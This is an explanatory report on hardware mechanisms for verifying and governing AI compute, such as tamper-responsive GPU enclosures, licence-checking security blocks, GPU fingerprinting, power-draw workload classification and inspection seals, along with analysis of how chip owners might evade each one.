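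Maintenance limits the size of the enclosure. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 has about a 97% chance ($1 - 0.95^{72}$) of at least one failure in its first year. Nobody could repair the failed GPU without opening the enclosure, so the builder would have to include spares. With one GPU per enclosure, a technician can replace the whole unit, but the enclosure has to fit that GPU closely.

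The 2024 memo predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The team began building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. *Technical Options* mentions a prototype that measures power at high resolution but describes no attack on a GPU enclosure. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the FlexHEG architecture or tested it against physical attacks.

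*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports eight attempts at the most drastic response to tampering, using explosives to destroy an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. Four destroyed the chip. In the others, the chip came loose or stayed intact, or the outcome was unclear. The tests did not examine whether sensors would detect an attacker in time. Explosives would also create legal and safety problems in shipping and in data centres.

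An owner could defeat FlexHEG by getting into the enclosure without triggering the sensors, by blocking the response to tampering, or by obtaining GPUs before the factory encloses them. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could get into the best existing enclosures. A year later, *Technical Options* judged that states probably could, at an unknown cost per device. If so, no existing enclosure meets the condition in the original memo.

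False alarms also limit these designs. If a million enclosures each had a 0.1% annual chance of a false alarm, they would disable about 1,000 working GPUs a year. Less sensitive sensors would reduce that loss but make it easier to break in undetected. A false alarm would be cheaper to recover from if the enclosure only wiped its keys instead of destroying the GPU, but an owner who wanted the computing power might not care about losing the keys.

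A physically unclonable function, or PUF, would avoid the need for a battery. It derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences, in this case the electrical properties of the mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting the mesh would change those properties, so the key could no longer be derived. *Technical Options* notes that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key is also in ordinary circuits while the chip uses it, and an attacker who had found a way in could try to read it there.

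### Licences that a chip can check without a secret

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an operating licence that the chip checks with a public key, so the check doesn't rely on a secret key that the owner could steal from the chip.

The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each controls a simple but essential function, such as part of an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and does not let its function run. Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs the number with a private key, and the signed number serves as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. An old licence does not work again because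 the block generates a new random number for each licence.

The small elliptic curve from the explanation of the bus attacks shows why the block needs no secret. There the signer's private key was 7, the message hash $h$ was 10, and the signature was $r = 13$ and $s = 4$. The block stores only the public key $Q = 7G = (0,6)$. It computes

$$P = (h s^{-1})\,G + (r s^{-1})\,Q$$

and accepts the licence if the first coordinate of $P$ equals $r$. Modulo 19, the inverse of 4 is 5, so the multipliers are $10 \times 5 \equiv 12$ and $13 \times 5 \equiv 8$. The result is $12G + 8Q = (13,10)$, whose first coordinate is 13, so the signature is valid. An owner who recorded every value in this calculation would learn only numbers that are already public, and at real sizes these do not reveal the private key.

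The owner's best option is to change the circuit so that it no longer needs a licence. A focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, could bypass a block or fix its allowance at a high value. Petrie's main defence is the number of blocks. If an attacker has to edit 5,000 of them and each edit has a 99.9% chance of succeeding without damaging the chip, the chance that all of them succeed is $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7%, and the attacker would have to repeat the work on every chip. Petrie also notes that the features on advanced AI chips are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve.

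Petrie assumes the attacker is a secret, well-funded private project, for example with a billion dollars, that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious case is a state that attacks openly and may also influence the chip's design or manufacture. If the state altered the design before production, it would not need to edit any finished chip.

The calculation for 5,000 edits also assumes that the blocks fail independently. A logical error in their shared design would affect all of them, and a program that used only parts of the chip that no block controlled would bypass them all. Petrie therefore recommends using several different block designs and auditing the chip's layout. Some of the alternative designs store a secret key or a string of secret bits, in case someone breaks public-key cryptography. These secrets would again give an owner something to extract, though Petrie would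 give each block a different secret so that reading one did not unlock the others.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Ansari considers this budget tight once designers add protection against voltage glitching and against attacks that read secrets from power use. The main design holds no secrets, so it has little need for the second protection, but its blocks do need protection against glitching. Even if this made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would use about 5% of the H100's transistors, and a designer could use fewer blocks.

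A more serious limit is that a block has no secret with which to prove which chip it belongs to, so the authoriser can't tell where a random number came from. A licensed data centre could submit requests from smuggled chips as if they were its own. The authoriser could still cap the number of licences it issued to that customer, so the data centre would have to leave some of its own chips idle to run the smuggled ones. To prevent the substitution altogether, the authoriser would need separate evidence of each chip's identity.

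The authoriser's private key would also become a very valuable target. Petrie proposes fixing the public key permanently in the circuit so that an owner can't replace it, but then the authoriser can't replace it either if the private key is stolen. Requiring several organisations to sign each licence would make a theft harder, and using different keys for different batches would limit the damage.

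### Recognising a chip by its physical traits

Because an owner may be able to copy a chip's signing key, Tee and Happel identify the chip by small differences between GPUs of the same model. Their program makes many parts of a GPU compete to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. The order depends on the individual chip and on a seed, a number that sets which threads take part and how long each waits.

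Before the sale, the manufacturer or regulator would run the program with many seeds and store the answers. Later, it would send the GPU one of those seeds and compare the GPU's answer with the stored one. Using a new seed for each check prevents the owner from reusing an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of each ten runs for registration and two for verification. A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two runs raised the rate to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

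At 98.8% accuracy, a check of 1,000 GPUs would misidentify about 12, and probably more, because a larger group contains more similar pairs. The tests also did not establish whether the results stay the same as a GPU ages, moves to another building or runs at a different temperature.

The accuracy figures measure how well the method tells genuine GPUs apart, not whether an owner could imitate one, which Tee and Happel leave to future work. An owner who could model a GPU well enough to predict its responses could put a decoy in its place, just as an owner with a copied key could.

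Timing is another problem when the program is used to verify location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, but forwarding a challenge from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back adds only about 25 milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the GPU's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds and could hide the GPU's move to Shenzhen. A regulator would therefore need a much shorter program, or one whose running time the owner could not reduce.

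Registering one seed with eight runs takes about 23 seconds, so storing enough answers for a daily check over five years would occupy each GPU for about 12 hours before it is sold.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a different trait, the time each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of its memory. The aim is to let customers check that the provider has not substituted another GPU for the one they rented. A program summarises the measurements in a certificate, which also includes hashes of the program and its settings and evidence of the machine's rough location.

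Alpay and Alpay measured five rented GPUs. One ran under full load for six hours, and the typical variation in its measurements was 0.09 clock cycles. In a test on two GPUs, software assigned all 358 sets of measurements to the correct GPU. But these were an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which have different numbers of processing units, so the test doesn't show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim.

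Because the measurements are stable and the certificate's formula includes no random challenge, an owner who wanted to cheat could save a genuine set of timings and submit it again after moving the GPU. Alpay and Alpay did not test such a replay, and they acknowledge that a host can refuse to run the program. Their method is more useful to a customer who suspects a careless or greedy provider than to a regulator who suspects the owner.

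### Measuring the work from outside

An inspector can also collect evidence without trusting the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The operator could change the readings of the GPU's own power counters in software, but not those of the probe, because it belongs to the verifier.

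Training draws power in a recognisable, repeating pattern. The GPU processes a batch of data, works backwards to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and then updates them. The update uses less power than the other steps because the GPU mostly waits for memory during this step. Inference, in which a trained model processes a user's input, has no update step.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software classified each recording as training, inference or other computation. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 55% for always choosing the most common class.

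They then made 680 recordings in which the operator disguised training as inference. The table gives 95% intervals, over the 17 models, for the share of these recordings that the software classified as training.

| Type of training | Software that had seen only ordinary work | Software that had also seen the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, undisguised | 94–100% | 100% |
| Update split into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
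| GPU slowed down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Small updates mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same small updates, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The hardest disguise to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of parameters. The update took up about 1% of each recording. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during the update, and the software caught almost all of these cases. They designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result does not show how well it would work against an operator who knew about it and tried to fill in the dip.

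The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the effect on speed. In the earlier treaty example, 10,000 GPUs needed 29 days to perform $10^{25}$ operations. If a disguise halved their speed, a state hiding the run would need 58 days or twice as many GPUs, which would give inspectors more time or more places to find it.

These results come from one GPU and from models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest systems. The inference recordings cover only the processing of input text, not the generation of a reply. Gargiulo and Kulp do not present their four disguises as a full test against a determined operator.

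The probe has to stay on the right cable, and an operator could try to power the GPU from another source or connect a decoy to the monitored cable. Gargiulo and Kulp say that the probe would need tamper protection and probably continuous on-site supervision. Power measurement therefore removes the need to trust a signing key but requires protecting a sensor in the owner's building.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor GPU use without installing a sensor. The verifier sends the GPU demanding tasks at random times and measures how quickly it responds. One task requires many parallel calculations, another requires a long sequence of steps that can't be run in parallel, and a third requires large matrix multiplications like those in AI training. A further test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory,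 since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. If the GPU is secretly busy with other work, its responses should arrive late.

Monfared and colleagues designed these tests for a setting in which the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU, but they call the results heuristic indicators rather than proofs. An owner with an undeclared GPU of the same model could run the tests on it while the declared one did the hidden work. The tests also take computing time and electricity away from the owner's useful work.

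### Seals, inspectors and the nuclear model

Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be impossible to break. When the chips' owner is a state, this argument depends on inspection. Opening a chip leaves marks, so a state that attacks its own chips risks discovery if inspectors can examine them and compare them with a register. The hardware then only has to preserve evidence of tampering, and the consequences of being caught deter the state.

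This follows the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, inspects sites, installs surveillance equipment, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. These measures leave it physically possible to divert material, but a state that cheats has to defeat several kinds of evidence.

Better tamper evidence reduces the number of chips that inspectors need to examine. If a fraction $f$ of a large number of chips has been altered and an inspector notices an alteration with probability $p$, the chance of missing every altered chip in a random sample of $n$ is

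$$(1 - fp)^n$$

Suppose a state has altered 1% of its chips, the share it needed for the hidden training run. Inspectors who sample 300 chips have about a 5% chance of missing the violation if they always recognise an altered chip, and a 22% chance if they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine. A reliable seal raises $p$, the probability that they recognise an altered chip, even if it doesn't stop the attack.

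Seals would also help detect attacks on today's servers. Someone who fitted an interposer for an hour and removed it might leave no mark on the processor, but they would have to break the seal to open the server. The seal would have to be in place before the owner could steal the server's attestation key, or the server would need a new key after sealing.

*Technical Options* recommends starting with tamper evidence because it needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. It estimates that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce a usable system within one to three years. It notes that Cold War seals were reportedly breakable, and recommends hiring outside experts to attack the new design. Repairs would need their own rules, because an owner could disguise tampering as maintenance.

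The nuclear comparison is weaker in other respects. Ansari points out that nuclear material is radioactive, which helps officials detect it at borders, whereas AI chips emit nothing comparable. Inspectors also would not find a secret data centre by randomly sampling declared chips; they would need sales records, electricity data or intelligence.

Inspectors may also discover a violation too late. A state could finish a hidden 29-day training run between two quarterly inspections and copy the resulting model to other machines. The FlexHEG memo similarly objects to relying on penalties after the fact, which might be useless if a violation had catastrophic effects. This is the main reason to prefer an enclosure that disables the chip immediately, if someone can build one that works. If a treaty's parties could tolerate a violation for a few months, seals would be preferable because they would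 cost less and would not destroy working GPUs by mistake.

The main limitation of tamper evidence is that inspectors need access to the chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it is useful only where inspections are possible, and smugglers will not allow them. A state may refuse inspection because its data centre holds military secrets or because it is hiding a violation, and the other parties can't always tell which. Secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse if inspectors examine only a seal on the outside of an enclosure and not the data inside, but they still have to enter the building.

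A treaty could count refusing inspection as a violation in itself, but the IAEA works with the consent of member states and cannot force its way into a site or switch it off. An authoriser would have more power than the IAEA, because it could withhold operating licences from a data centre that kept inspectors out. Many states would object to that power for the same reason they object to remote disablement.
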